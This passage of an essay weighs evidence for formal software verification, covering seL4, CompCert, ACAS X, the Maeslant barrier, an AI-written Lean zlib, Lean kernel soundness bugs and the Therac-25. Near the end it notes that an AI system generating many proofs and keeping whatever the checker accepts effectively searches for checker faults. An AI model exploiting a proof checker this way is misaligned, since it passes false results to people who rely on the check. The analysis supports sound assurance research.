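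ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* reports that in November 2003 Astrée took 80 minutes to prove that the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software, 132,000 lines of C, contained no run-time errors. The researchers then extended the tool to the A380's software, which was still in development. That analysis took 14 hours and produced no false alarms, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019).

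Only the A380 result strictly counts as proof before use, because the A340 had been carrying passengers since 1993. Astrée found nothing wrong with the A340's program, so that result mostly shows that Airbus's programmers and testers had already kept run-time errors out by ordinary means.

The proof also depends on assumptions, which Feret (2013) lists in *ASTREE overview*. They include the rules of the C language, the standard for computer arithmetic, the range of each input and the longest time the program will run. Running time matters because some errors take a long time to build up. A counter that rises 100 times a second and can hold numbers up to about 2.1 billion will overflow after 248 days. An engineer can prove the program safe by assuming that the computer never runs that long, but the airline then has to switch it off in time.

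More importantly, a flight-control program could pass Astrée's analysis and still push the nose down when the pilot pulls back on the stick. Astrée proves that the program will run without run-time errors, but engineers need other evidence that its outputs are correct.

Regulators judge airborne software by the standard DO-178C, whose objectives developers traditionally meet through reviews and tests. In 2011 the American standards body RTCA added a supplement, DO-333, which lets developers meet some of these objectives with formal analysis. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it might not, and developers must justify every assumption. An Astrée result can count towards the objective that source code be accurate and consistent, but not towards showing that the code meets its functional requirements. Developers must still test the software on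 the aircraft's actual computer, because a proof about source code can't establish how the hardware behaves.

### ACAS X

When two aircraft come too close, a collision-avoidance system tells the pilots to climb or descend. ACAS X, a new system of this kind from the US Federal Aviation Administration, chooses its advisories from a table that a computer works out in advance. The table is far too large for anyone to check by reading.

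In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues asked in which positions an advisory would be safe. They needed to reason about a *hybrid system*, one that combines separate decisions with continuous motion. Some invented numbers show the kind of calculation involved. Two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same height, and passing within 100 feet vertically counts as a collision. The system tells one pilot to climb at 25 feet per second. The pilot takes 5 seconds to react and then accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared, which takes about 3 more seconds to reach the required rate. After that, the height gained *t* seconds after the advisory is

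25(*t* − 5) − 39 feet

This reaches 100 feet when *t* is about 10.6 seconds. The advisory is safe if the aircraft will meet in more than 10.6 seconds, and unsafe if they will meet sooner. If the pilot takes 8 seconds to react instead of 5, the limit rises to 13.6 seconds.

A single encounter is easy to calculate, but the system can issue new advisories at any time. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), a later paper that uses the ACAS X proof as a test case, gives the form of the safety theorem. Writing *L* for the condition that an advisory is safe, it is

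(*init* ∧ *L*) → [((*advisory*; ?*L* ∪ *skip*); *acc*; *motion*)<sup>∗</sup>] *nocol*

The part in square brackets describes what can happen. The system either issues a new advisory that satisfies *L* or keeps the old one (*skip*). The pilot then chooses an acceleration, and the aircraft move according to the equations of motion. The star means that this cycle can repeat any number of times. By the theorem, if the aircraft start in a safe position, no sequence of cycles ends in a collision (*nocol*). The proof uses induction, like the proof about the level crossing, but each step is one cycle instead of one transition.

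The theorem applies to any system that issues only advisories satisfying *L*. To check whether ACAS X was such a system, Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues compared *L* with the advisories of the version then under development. They found cases where the advisories did not satisfy *L*.

These conflicts would not necessarily have led to collisions. *L* requires an advisory to remain safe without any further advisory, and a second one might still have prevented a collision. The researchers then defined a wider set of positions that allows for this. But the developers could learn from the conflicts where to look while they could still change the table, which is much better than finding out from a near miss.

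The first models also assumed that the other aircraft would keep to a predictable course. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the other pilot makes independent choices. This approach much better describes a pilot who has not noticed the danger or turns the wrong way.

### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's *kernel* is the part with unrestricted access to the hardware, so an error in it can undermine every other program on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that a complete general-purpose kernel behaves exactly as its specification requires. They knew of no earlier proof of this kind.

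They described the kernel at three levels of detail.

| Level | Size | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of logic | What each request to the kernel does |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines of logic, generated from a 5,700-line prototype | How the kernel does it, with all its data structures |
| Implementation | 8,700 lines of C | The code that runs |

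They then proved that each level refines the one above it. As with the train doors, each proof needed a rule linking the states of the two levels. They showed that for every step the lower level can take, the upper level can take a matching step, after which the rule still holds. The first proof was 110,000 lines long and the second was 55,000. The Isabelle theorem prover checked both.

By design, the model of the programs running on top of the kernel allows anything a program can do, so the theorem covers faulty and malicious programs as well as good ones. Within the proof's assumptions, no program can crash the kernel or trap it in an endless loop.

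Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel of the same kind would need 6 person-years of proof. In an earlier attempt, in the 1970s, a team at UCLA spent five person-years on a secure version of Unix, finished only 20% of its proofs, and had to simplify the kernel in ways that made it ten times slower.

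Before the C proof began in earnest, student projects and work to adapt the kernel to another processor had found 16 defects in the code. The proof found another 144. Most had simple causes, such as typing mistakes, but many could have crashed the kernel or let in an attacker. In one, the hardware used 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but a line of code checked for zero. The earlier proof, between the two specifications, had found deeper problems and led to about 500 changes, roughly half of which corrected errors in the design or its algorithms.

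Klein and colleagues presented their result on a slide as "0 bugs", with an asterisk and the note "conditions apply". The conditions in 2009 were that the compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code, the handling of memory caches and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel worked correctly. Some of these were practical choices rather than limits of the method; Xavier Leroy, for example, had already verified a C compiler. The verified code also did not yet include the fast route for messages between programs, which gave the kernel its competitive speed.

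Klein and colleagues accepted that their proof can't rule out specification errors, but replied that the specification is a third the length of the code and much easier to reason about.

Changing the kernel could also take a lot of work. Adding a simple feature took a day of programming and less than a week of proof. But a new kind of single-use permission, which changed less than 5% of the code, broke assumptions throughout the proof and took about a person-year to verify again.

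seL4 has been open source since 2014, and a foundation set up in 2020 looks after it. Researchers have since proved that the specification enforces security properties such as keeping programs from reading each other's data, and they have extended the proofs to more processors, though not every version of the kernel has every proof. Outside teams have tried to break into systems built on seL4, and their attempts are a harder test than years of uneventful use.

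### The Maeslant storm-surge barrier

The Maeslant barrier protects Rotterdam from the North Sea. Two floating steel walls, each as large as the Eiffel Tower, normally rest in docks beside the shipping channel. When a storm threatens, they float out into the channel, fill with water and sink onto the bottom.

A computer system called BOS decides when to close the barrier. *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods* (Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans, 1999) reports that people would make a mistake in a task this complex about one time in a thousand, which the designers thought was too often. BOS had to fail on fewer than one in 10,000 demands to close the barrier, and fewer than one in 100,000 demands to open it. Failing to open is worse because river water building up behind the walls could destroy the barrier.

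The developers used a notation called Z to describe what each part of the system should do. They used Spin, a tool that explores every possible order of events in a model, for communication between the parts. They wrote 20,000 lines of formal specification and 450,000 lines of C++. The work took about 25 person-years, and the system went into operation in October 1998, on time and within budget. Woodcock (2009), in *Verification & Formal Methods*, notes that engineers also used Spin to find design errors on the Cassini and Mars rover missions.

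But the developers didn't prove any of the program correct. They found most of their errors just by writing the specification, which exposed omissions and ambiguities in the Dutch text. BOS is therefore more an example of specification before use than of proof.

Eight years later, the barrier failed its official assessment. Dutch law required it to close successfully at least 99.9% of the time. Bijl (2006), in *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering*, reports that it met neither this requirement nor the separate one for opening. An outside review judged that one failure in 100 closures, ten times the rate the law allowed, was realistic and attainable if the operators completed a programme of improvements that included better maintenance. The higher failure rate raised the water level that some dikes had to be able to withstand by as much as 20 centimetres. Rijkswaterstaat's *Systeemanalyse Rijn-Maasmonding*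 examined whether the operators could compensate by changing the water level at which the barrier closes.

These figures describe the whole barrier, including its pumps, valves, doors and power supply, and they don't show that the software was to blame. If BOS met its target of one failure in 10,000, it would account for only a hundredth of the barrier's failures, and a perfect proof of it would have made almost no difference to Rotterdam's safety.

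No one established that BOS met its target, either. The barrier first closed for a storm in November 2007, nine years after the software went into service. Supporting a claim of one failure in 1,000 closures takes about 3,000 closures without a failure, by the same statistics that apply to flight software. With one test closure a year and an occasional storm, that would take most of 3,000 years.

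Researchers later checked parts of the barrier's software more closely. One group compared the C++ code for a single component of BOS with its Z specification and found discrepancies, according to *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025). In *Formal verification on the Maeslant Barrier Locomobile software*, Visscher modelled the software for the machines that push the walls into the channel and checked 17 properties. Four were false because of errors in the description of the system.

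Beers and colleagues modelled the system that controls the pumps, valves and dock doors. Its design document contained 15,000 lines of low-level code that nobody had formally checked. The model had about 5 × 10¹⁴ states, and the tools could check any one property in under 40 minutes. Of 40 properties, 36 held on the first check. A few held after the researchers corrected the wording, including one that the barrier's experts had made false on purpose to test whether the tools would detect the error. One described a function that no longer existed. While building the model, the researchers also found a fault in the design document. When some pumps failed, the system could switch on more pumps than the electricity supply allowed.

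Beers and colleagues conclude "without any hesitation" that formal methods can handle software of this complexity. Their results support this for the design, but they did not check the running code. They also restricted the water levels and left out some combinations of failed pumps.

*Lessons learned in the application of formal methods* reports that the original specification has become cumbersome to maintain, because fewer engineers in industry still know Z and Spin's modelling language.

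### Which software engineers managed to prove

Engineers kept the proved parts small. Klein and colleagues moved device drivers and decisions about memory out of the kernel, avoided several features of C, and let the kernel run on only one processor at a time. On line 14, programmers used B only for the safety-critical software. BOS was much larger than either, and its developers judged that deriving the code formally from the specification would cost more than it was worth.

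A program's size matters less when the property to be proved is modest. Astrée checked 132,000 lines in 80 minutes because it looked only for run-time errors. Klein and colleagues needed about 20 lines of proof for every line of C to show full agreement with a specification. So a claim that somebody has "verified" a program means little until we know what they proved about it.

The requirements also had to be fairly stable. A metro line keeps the same tracks and doors for decades, and the seL4 team could avoid changes that would have meant reworking the proof. A company that changed its product every week would have to redo the proof each time or sell a product that the proof no longer described.

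Somebody also had to be able to write the requirement down. "No train leaves with a door open" and "no division by zero" are easy to state, but "protect Rotterdam" is harder. BOS closes the barrier when its hydrological model predicts that the water will rise too high, so even a complete proof of BOS would not have shown that the prediction was right.

### What the service records can show

We can't tell from line 14's impressive record how much of the credit belongs to the proof. RATP and its suppliers also had skilled engineers, plenty of time, a generous budget and a thorough programme of tests, and companies tend to choose proof for projects that have all of these. To isolate the effect of proof, we would want to compare line 14 with a similar driverless line whose engineers took the same care but did not use proof. Lille has run driverless trains without the B method since 1983, but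 its system is older and simpler, so the comparison would not be fair.

The record is also too short to support the strongest claims. If line 14 had run 30 trains day and night for 25 years without a dangerous software failure, those roughly 6.6 million train-hours would support a claim that such failures happen no more than about once in 2 million hours. Airliner systems have to be hundreds of times more reliable than that.

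Airliners already had very few accidents before Astrée existed, so even if the tool removed every remaining run-time error from Airbus's software, the accident figures would barely change.

Defects that engineers found before use are better evidence, because they allow a comparison on the same piece of software. The proof of seL4 uncovered 144 defects in the C code, nine times as many as earlier use had. The ratio probably overstates the proof's advantage, since the earlier use consisted of a few student projects rather than serious testing, and professional testers would surely have found some of the 144. But those were real defects in code that people were already running.

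Chaudron and colleagues report that most problems in BOS arose in modules that the developers had not specified formally, or had specified badly because they were short of time. That favours formal methods, but a rushed module is likely to have more faults whatever method its programmers use. The evidence also comes from interviews with people who had worked on the project, not from measurements. Chaudron and colleagues add that no comparison with a conventional process was possible, because the developers had used formal methods on the real system instead of trying them out on a parallel copy.

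## Experiments and independent searches for faults in verified software

Much of the evidence about line 14 and the Maeslant barrier's software came from people who had worked on them. Outsiders with no stake in a proof can search verified software for faults, and sometimes they can search ordinary software in the same way and compare the results.

### Random programs and a verified compiler

Xavier Leroy's CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it and ten other compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that do some computation and print a checksum of their variables. The researchers compiled the same program with several compilers and compared the checksums. If one checksum differed from the rest, the compiler that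 produced it almost certainly had a bug.

The hard part was generating programs with only one correct output. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation whose result is undefined, such as reading through a null pointer, and another 52 where the compiler may choose between outcomes. A program that depends on any of these can give different results under two correct compilers. Csmith therefore analyses each fragment of code as it is generated and discards any that would make the program ambiguous.

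In three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Some of these compilers were routinely used for safety-critical equipment.

CompCert had eight bugs that made it generate wrong code. Six were in the part that reads the source program, the front end, which the proof did not cover. One of these affected the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the result should be 1 (true), but CompCert's code returned 0. The compiler had presumably treated both sides as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into the largest possible value.

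The other two bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. One of the processor's instructions has 16 bits for an offset, enough for values from −32,768 to 32,767. The model left out this limit, and CompCert produced an instruction with an offset of −44,432. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instruction, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would.

Csmith mainly tests a compiler's middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. CompCert's proof covers these stages, and Yang and colleagues found no bugs in them after about six CPU-years of testing. They found bugs in the same stages of every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to parts of the front end, partly because of their reports.

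This study is the most direct comparison of verified and ordinary software in this record, because the same people applied the same tests to both. CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, which gives it fewer chances to go wrong. But the researchers also found bugs in TCC, a compiler that hardly optimises at all.

Testing alone also achieved a lot. On a million random programs, LLVM 1.9 produced wrong code in about 0.2% of cases and LLVM 2.8 in 0.0002%, partly because its developers had fixed bugs that Csmith exposed. But Yang and colleagues measured that improvement with Csmith itself, which generated no programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so LLVM's low error rate may not hold for programs that use them. CompCert's proof covers many programs of kinds that Csmith never generated.

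### Three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that it keeps working if one fails. The servers follow a *protocol*, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent, and programmers often get these rules wrong. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for faults in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 faults by reading the code, writing test cases and building a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages and interrupted writes to disk.

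Eleven of the faults were in or around the *shim layer*, the unproved code that connects the proved code to the network and the disk. Chapar's protocol assumes a reliable network, for example, but its shim layer sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. Verdi's shim layer deleted the old saved copy of its data before the new copy was on disk, so a crash in between lost the data. Nine of the 11 faults could make a server crash or hang. IronFleet had the least unproved code of the three systems and no faults in its shim layer.

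One of the 11 faults is hard to classify. If one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server ran out of stack memory and crashed while listing the requests the other had missed. Verdi's tools had generated the failing function from proved code. The proof established that the function would return the right list, but it assumed unlimited memory.

Three faults were in the tools that check or build the proved programs. IronFleet's build program read the error count in the verifier's report. When the theorem prover crashed, that count was still zero, and the build program stopped reading before it reached the message about the crash, so it accepted any program. The prover did crash, because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries.

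The last two faults were in specifications. Suppose a customer deposits £50, the network duplicates the message, and the bank's servers add £100. IronFleet had code to discard repeated requests, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers confirmed this but did not consider it a bug. They had known about the gap and said the application could remove the duplicates. A proof can't settle this disagreement, because it was about what the system should do.

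The researchers searched specifically for faults in the protocols and found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are larger and have many more users.

In the unverified systems, 12 of the 58 bugs that concerned communication, recovery, saved data or the protocol were protocol bugs. If the 11 faults in the verified servers had followed the same proportions, about two would have been in the protocol. None were, and a rough calculation puts the chance of that at about 8%. This favours proof, but three prototypes are a small sample.

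### An attack on a helicopter

Human attackers can adapt to what they find. In 2012 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, began the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. A *red team* of professional attackers tried to break into vehicles before and after engineers rebuilt the vehicles' software. At the start the attackers could take over a small quadcopter. The engineers then rewrote its flight software in languages that rule out common memory errors and used the seL4 kernel to keep trusted and untrusted programs apart.

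The programme used the same approach on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. DARPA gave the red team six weeks and initial control of an onboard system that ran the camera. The team failed to break out of that system or interfere with the flight.

The attackers started inside the helicopter's software, which made this a demanding test of how well seL4 keeps programs apart. But it revealed little about how much the proof contributed, because the engineers had changed the architecture and the programming languages as well as the kernel, and nobody rebuilt a second helicopter with equal care on an unproved kernel. Most of the helicopter's software also had no full proof of correctness. One capable team failed in six weeks, but a better-funded attacker with more time might have succeeded.

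### What proof costs

When the study of distributed systems appeared, Jones (2017) objected in a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, that it made the wrong comparison. He wanted to know which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of resources. Nobody has run that experiment on a large system, but two older studies of software written by the British company Praxis measured part of what he asked for.

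The SHOLIS system advises a warship's crew whether a helicopter can safely take off or land in the current wind and sea. A British defence standard required its developer, Praxis, to use formal methods. Praxis engineers wrote roughly 150 proofs about the specification, which filled 500 pages, and later proved about 9,000 conditions about the code. In 2000 Steve King and three engineers from Praxis published a paper comparing the faults found by each activity in the project with the effort it had taken.

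| Activity | Share of project effort | Share of faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the specification | 2.5% | 16% |
| Tests of individual units of code | 25% | 16% |
| Proofs about the code | 4.5% | 5% |
| Tests of the whole system | 9.5% | 21.5% |

For the same effort, proofs about the specification found about ten times as many faults as unit tests and nearly three times as many as tests of the whole system. Proofs about the code did better than unit tests but worse than system tests.

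The order of the work probably exaggerates the advantage of the specification proofs, because they came early, when there were more faults left to find, and later tests got no credit for faults the proofs had already found. The percentages also count a misspelt label and a dangerous error equally. Still, finding a fault in a specification before anyone writes the code avoids having to rewrite the code later. Praxis could not have dropped the system tests, which found more than a fifth of the faults.

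Shari Lawrence Pfleeger and Les Hatton studied an information system for London's air-traffic controllers in 1997. Its roughly 200,000 lines of C had fewer than one reported fault per thousand lines after delivery, a good result for the time. Praxis had specified the system formally but had used formal methods to design only some parts of it, so Pfleeger and Hatton could compare those parts with the rest.

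The formally designed parts needed fewer corrections after delivery. But they had shown no clear advantage before delivery, and Pfleeger and Hatton did not conclude that formal design alone had made the code better. The formal specification seemed to have encouraged programmers to write simple modules with few connections between them, which testers could check thoroughly. Different people had also worked on different parts. Praxis relied very little on proofs to show that this system was correct, so the study is mainly evidence about precise specification.

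Both studies describe a company that specialised in these methods. An ordinary firm would have to train its staff first and might find fewer faults for the same money.

### An AI-written proof and 105 million tests

Those costs assumed that people write the proofs. In 2026 ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a common library for compressing data, and proved it correct in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. Slides by Lean's developers add that it passed the test suite. For any data *d* smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level *l*, one of its main theorems is

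decompress(compress(*d*, *l*)) = *d*

The theorem means that nothing a user compresses is lost or altered. It does not by itself establish that the program compresses anything, since a program that left the data unchanged when compressing and decompressing would also satisfy it. The evidence that the program does compress data comes from the other proofs and the tests.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library, which is called lean-zip. The author removed the theorems and documentation and gave the code to an AI agent, which therefore did not know that anyone had verified it. The author feared that it might otherwise give up early. The agent used *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs to see what makes it fail. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the software 105,823,818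 times. They found two faults.

One was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes of memory. It keeps this total in 64 bits, which can only hold numbers below 2⁶⁴, so larger totals wrap round to zero and start again. A ZIP file can claim to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The sum is then

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

which wraps round to 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read the whole file into them, overwriting whatever lies beyond. A file of 156 bytes was enough to trigger this, and every version of Lean up to that point had the fault.

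The other fault was in lean-zip's own code for reading ZIP archives. The code did not check the size stated in the file, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop. The standard `unzip` program first compares the stated size with the file's actual size. Nobody had proved anything about this part of lean-zip. The investigator had nevertheless described everything left in the stripped copy, including the ZIP code, as verified, which shows how easily even someone examining a proof can misjudge what it covers.

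The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. This is weaker evidence for the value of proof than so many runs would usually provide, because Lean prevents most memory errors in any program, proved or not. The fuzzers found none in the unproved archive code either. To measure what the theorems added, someone would have to run the same fuzzers on an unproved Lean version and check that each file was unchanged after being compressed and decompressed.

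### Where the faults lay

Together, these searches found 26 faults in or around verified software, not counting a few crashes in CompCert that Yang and colleagues did not describe in detail. The count also excludes HACMS because it did not produce a comparable list.

| Location of the fault | CompCert | Distributed systems | lean-zip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification or model | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tools for proof and building | 0 | 3 | 0 |
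| Unproved code, libraries or runtime | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Proved code, in a respect the proof left out | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Proved code, contradicting its theorem | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the proofs are sound, the bottom row must be zero, so these searches in effect tested everything the theorems assumed. Fonseca and colleagues add that an error in a proved component survives only if a matching error in the specification or the tools hides it, while an error in the shim layer can survive without one.

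Most of the faults lay close to the boundary, where proved code depends on something that behaves differently from its description in the proof. Testers can therefore concentrate on the boundary, which takes far less work than testing a whole system. The distributed systems' interface code typically came to a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit to test such code and the proof tools, and it automatically detected 13 of the 16 faults they had found.

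The counts may exaggerate the pattern, though. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on the systems' source code and specifications, and acknowledge that they may have missed faults elsewhere in the trusted base, such as the operating system. Fuzzers are also good at triggering crashes but poor at detecting that a specification describes the wrong behavior. Finding that kind of fault requires knowing what the users wanted, as the dispute over IronFleet's duplicate requests shows.

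### When the proof checker is wrong

Every theorem in this section relies on a program that checked it. Lean's developers keep the essential part of their checker, the *kernel*, small so that people can examine it closely. In 2026 people using AI tools found several ways to make Lean accept false theorems.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes the easiest fault to follow, which was outside Lean's kernel, in a function that extracts part of a text string. Lean has a logical definition of this function for proofs and separate compiled code for running programs, and the two should always agree. But when someone requested one byte at an extremely large position, the logical definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code gave the whole string.

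Lean has an optional command, `native_decide`, that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. Using this command, the security company Trail of Bits proved by one route that a piece of text was empty and by another that it was not. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so a few more lines "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem. The company points out that a user could have caught this by having Lean list the theorem's assumptions, which included trust in the compiler.

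The July faults were in the kernel itself. On 22 July the developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had cruder ways to cheat. *Comparator*, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs from people who might be dishonest, was not vulnerable.

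Three days later Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of an obviously false statement, and the developers posted a fix an hour after his report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that this fault also let false proofs pass comparator.

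The developers explained the cause in a postmortem, which skybrian quoted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A programmer can define a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees. Because the smaller trees are inside another structure, the list, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary definition and checks that instead. If a definition had a parameter that none of its data used, the auxiliary version omitted it, so the kernel never checked the expression the programmer had supplied for it. Someone could derive a contradiction by supplying an ill-formed expression.

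Lean's usual input stage would have rejected the expression, so a user could trigger the fault only by sending the definition straight to the kernel. The developers call it an implementation bug and say Lean's underlying logic is sound.

Other programmers have written their own kernels for Lean, and a fault in one should show up when another disagrees. The false Collatz proof passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of *nanoda*, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda checked the parameter that Lean's kernel neglected, but it failed to check a type name elsewhere, and the proof exploited both omissions. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before Lean's came to light. Lean's developers conclude that independent checking still works if users keep both programs up to date, because the false proof had to exploit two different bugs.

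That conclusion may be too optimistic. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* reports that Lean's own kernel had also failed to match a type name in the same kind of expression. If so, the two programs shared one of the omissions. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the fault with the unused parameter because its author had copied that part of the design from Lean's kernel.

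The developers fixed more faults over the summer, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), published on 14 September, credits AI adversarial testing with finding three. The Lean Language Reference describes another fault, which is worrying because nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. The statement "some number is less than 2" has one proof that uses 0 and another that uses 1. If a user could extract the number from each proof, equal proofs would give 0 = 1.

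The kernel therefore has to stop anyone from extracting data from a proof. It first checked whether the source was a proof, but if the check was inconclusive, it treated the source as not a proof and allowed the extraction. IronFleet's build program had made a similar mistake when it treated a prover crash as a result with no errors. In both cases the safe response would have been to reject the proof.

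A second kernel catches many faults. The Lean Language Reference says some false proofs pass comparator unless the user also runs an external checker such as nanoda. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reassurance that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be in another, because programmers wrote them in different languages. Knight and Leveson's experiment gave reason to doubt this for programs in general, and the fault that nanoda shared is a direct counterexample.

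These faults take very odd definitions to trigger, so an honest programmer is unlikely to stumble on any of them. The risk is greater when an AI system generates many attempted proofs and keeps whatever the checker accepts, since that amounts to searching for the checker's faults even if nobody intends it. The proofs can also be too long for anyone to read. Trail of Bits mentions a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. For proofs like these, a second kernel is most useful if its author worked from Lean's logical rules instead of copying the first kernel's code.

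## Accident investigations: where software failures begin

Accident investigators, unlike fuzzers and red teams, start with the harm and trace it back to the decisions that made it possible. We can therefore use their reports to ask whether a proof of the code would have prevented it. The answers are partly guesswork for the Therac-25, the first Ariane 5 and the Boeing 737 MAX, because nobody had formally verified their software. But investigators documented all three cases well enough to show what a proof would have had to establish.

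### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs how the accidents happened from lawsuits and government files.

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment at a target, and a filter absorbed much of the X-ray output. A turntable moved the target and filter into the beam for X-rays and out of it for electron treatment. If the target was out of place, the strong beam could kill a patient. The earlier Therac-20 had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, AECL, decided not to duplicate all of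 them on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, noticed her mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. Two parts of the program were using her entry at the same time:

1. The first part read "X-ray", loaded the settings for an X-ray beam and began to adjust a set of magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
2. It was supposed to watch for changes during those seconds. But a subroutine cleared the flag that told it to look, so it stopped looking after the first short delay.
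3. The operator finished her correction within the 8 seconds.
4. The second part read "electron" and turned the turntable to the electron position.
5. The first part found that data entry was complete and allowed treatment to begin with the X-ray settings.

Programmers call this a *race condition*, because the result depends on which of two activities finishes first. The patient should have received 180 rads. Later simulations suggested the dose was 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second. The beam overwhelmed the dose sensors, so the screen showed an underdose and the message "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. The operator, who was used to harmless interruptions, pressed the key to proceed. The patient died five months later. In April the same fault gave a second patient at the hospital a fatal overdose. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the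 fault until the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, explained that they had to type quickly.

A different fault caused an overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program added 1 to a one-byte variable on each pass through a set-up routine and checked the turntable only if the variable was not zero. A byte holds only 256 values, so the variable returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check.

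AECL could have written the essential safety property in one line:

strong beam on ⇒ X-ray target in place

An attempt to prove this property would have failed at both faults, since each let the program reach a state that violated it. A proof of the code would probably have saved lives in this case. But AECL would first have had to write the property down, and in 1986 a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) complained of "an apparent lack of documentation on software specifications". The proof would also have assumed that the turntable's switches reported its position correctly.

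Protective hardware could have prevented the Therac-25 deaths without any mathematical proof. Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20 had the same race condition. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that the Therac-20 there blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it, and traced this to the unusual ways they edited the settings. Nobody was hurt because the machine's protective circuits stopped the beam each time.

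AECL had analyzed the machine's safety in March 1983, using a fault tree. The analysts gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", and justified neither number. They explicitly left out remaining programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them, and apparently considered only computer hardware failures. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been through 2,700 hours of testing, by which he meant 2,700 hours of use. By the 3/*t* rule, even 2,700 hours without a failure would only support a claim that the failure rate was at most about one in 900 hours.

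After the accidents, AECL's analysts assigned a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour to every kind of software failure. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* compares this to assigning the same rate to every possible failure of a car.

Unsupported numbers also delayed the discovery of the faults. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a switch, although its engineers could not make the switch fail. It modified the machine and announced that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient at Yakima developed strange burns that December, the hospital's staff did not believe the machine could be responsible, partly because of that claim, and they X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the burns.

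### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the cause to two identical units that measured the rocket's position and movement. Each unit tried to convert a number called the horizontal bias into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number was too large, so the conversion caused an error. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error, and both did, the backup a fraction of a second before the active one. The main computer then processed diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

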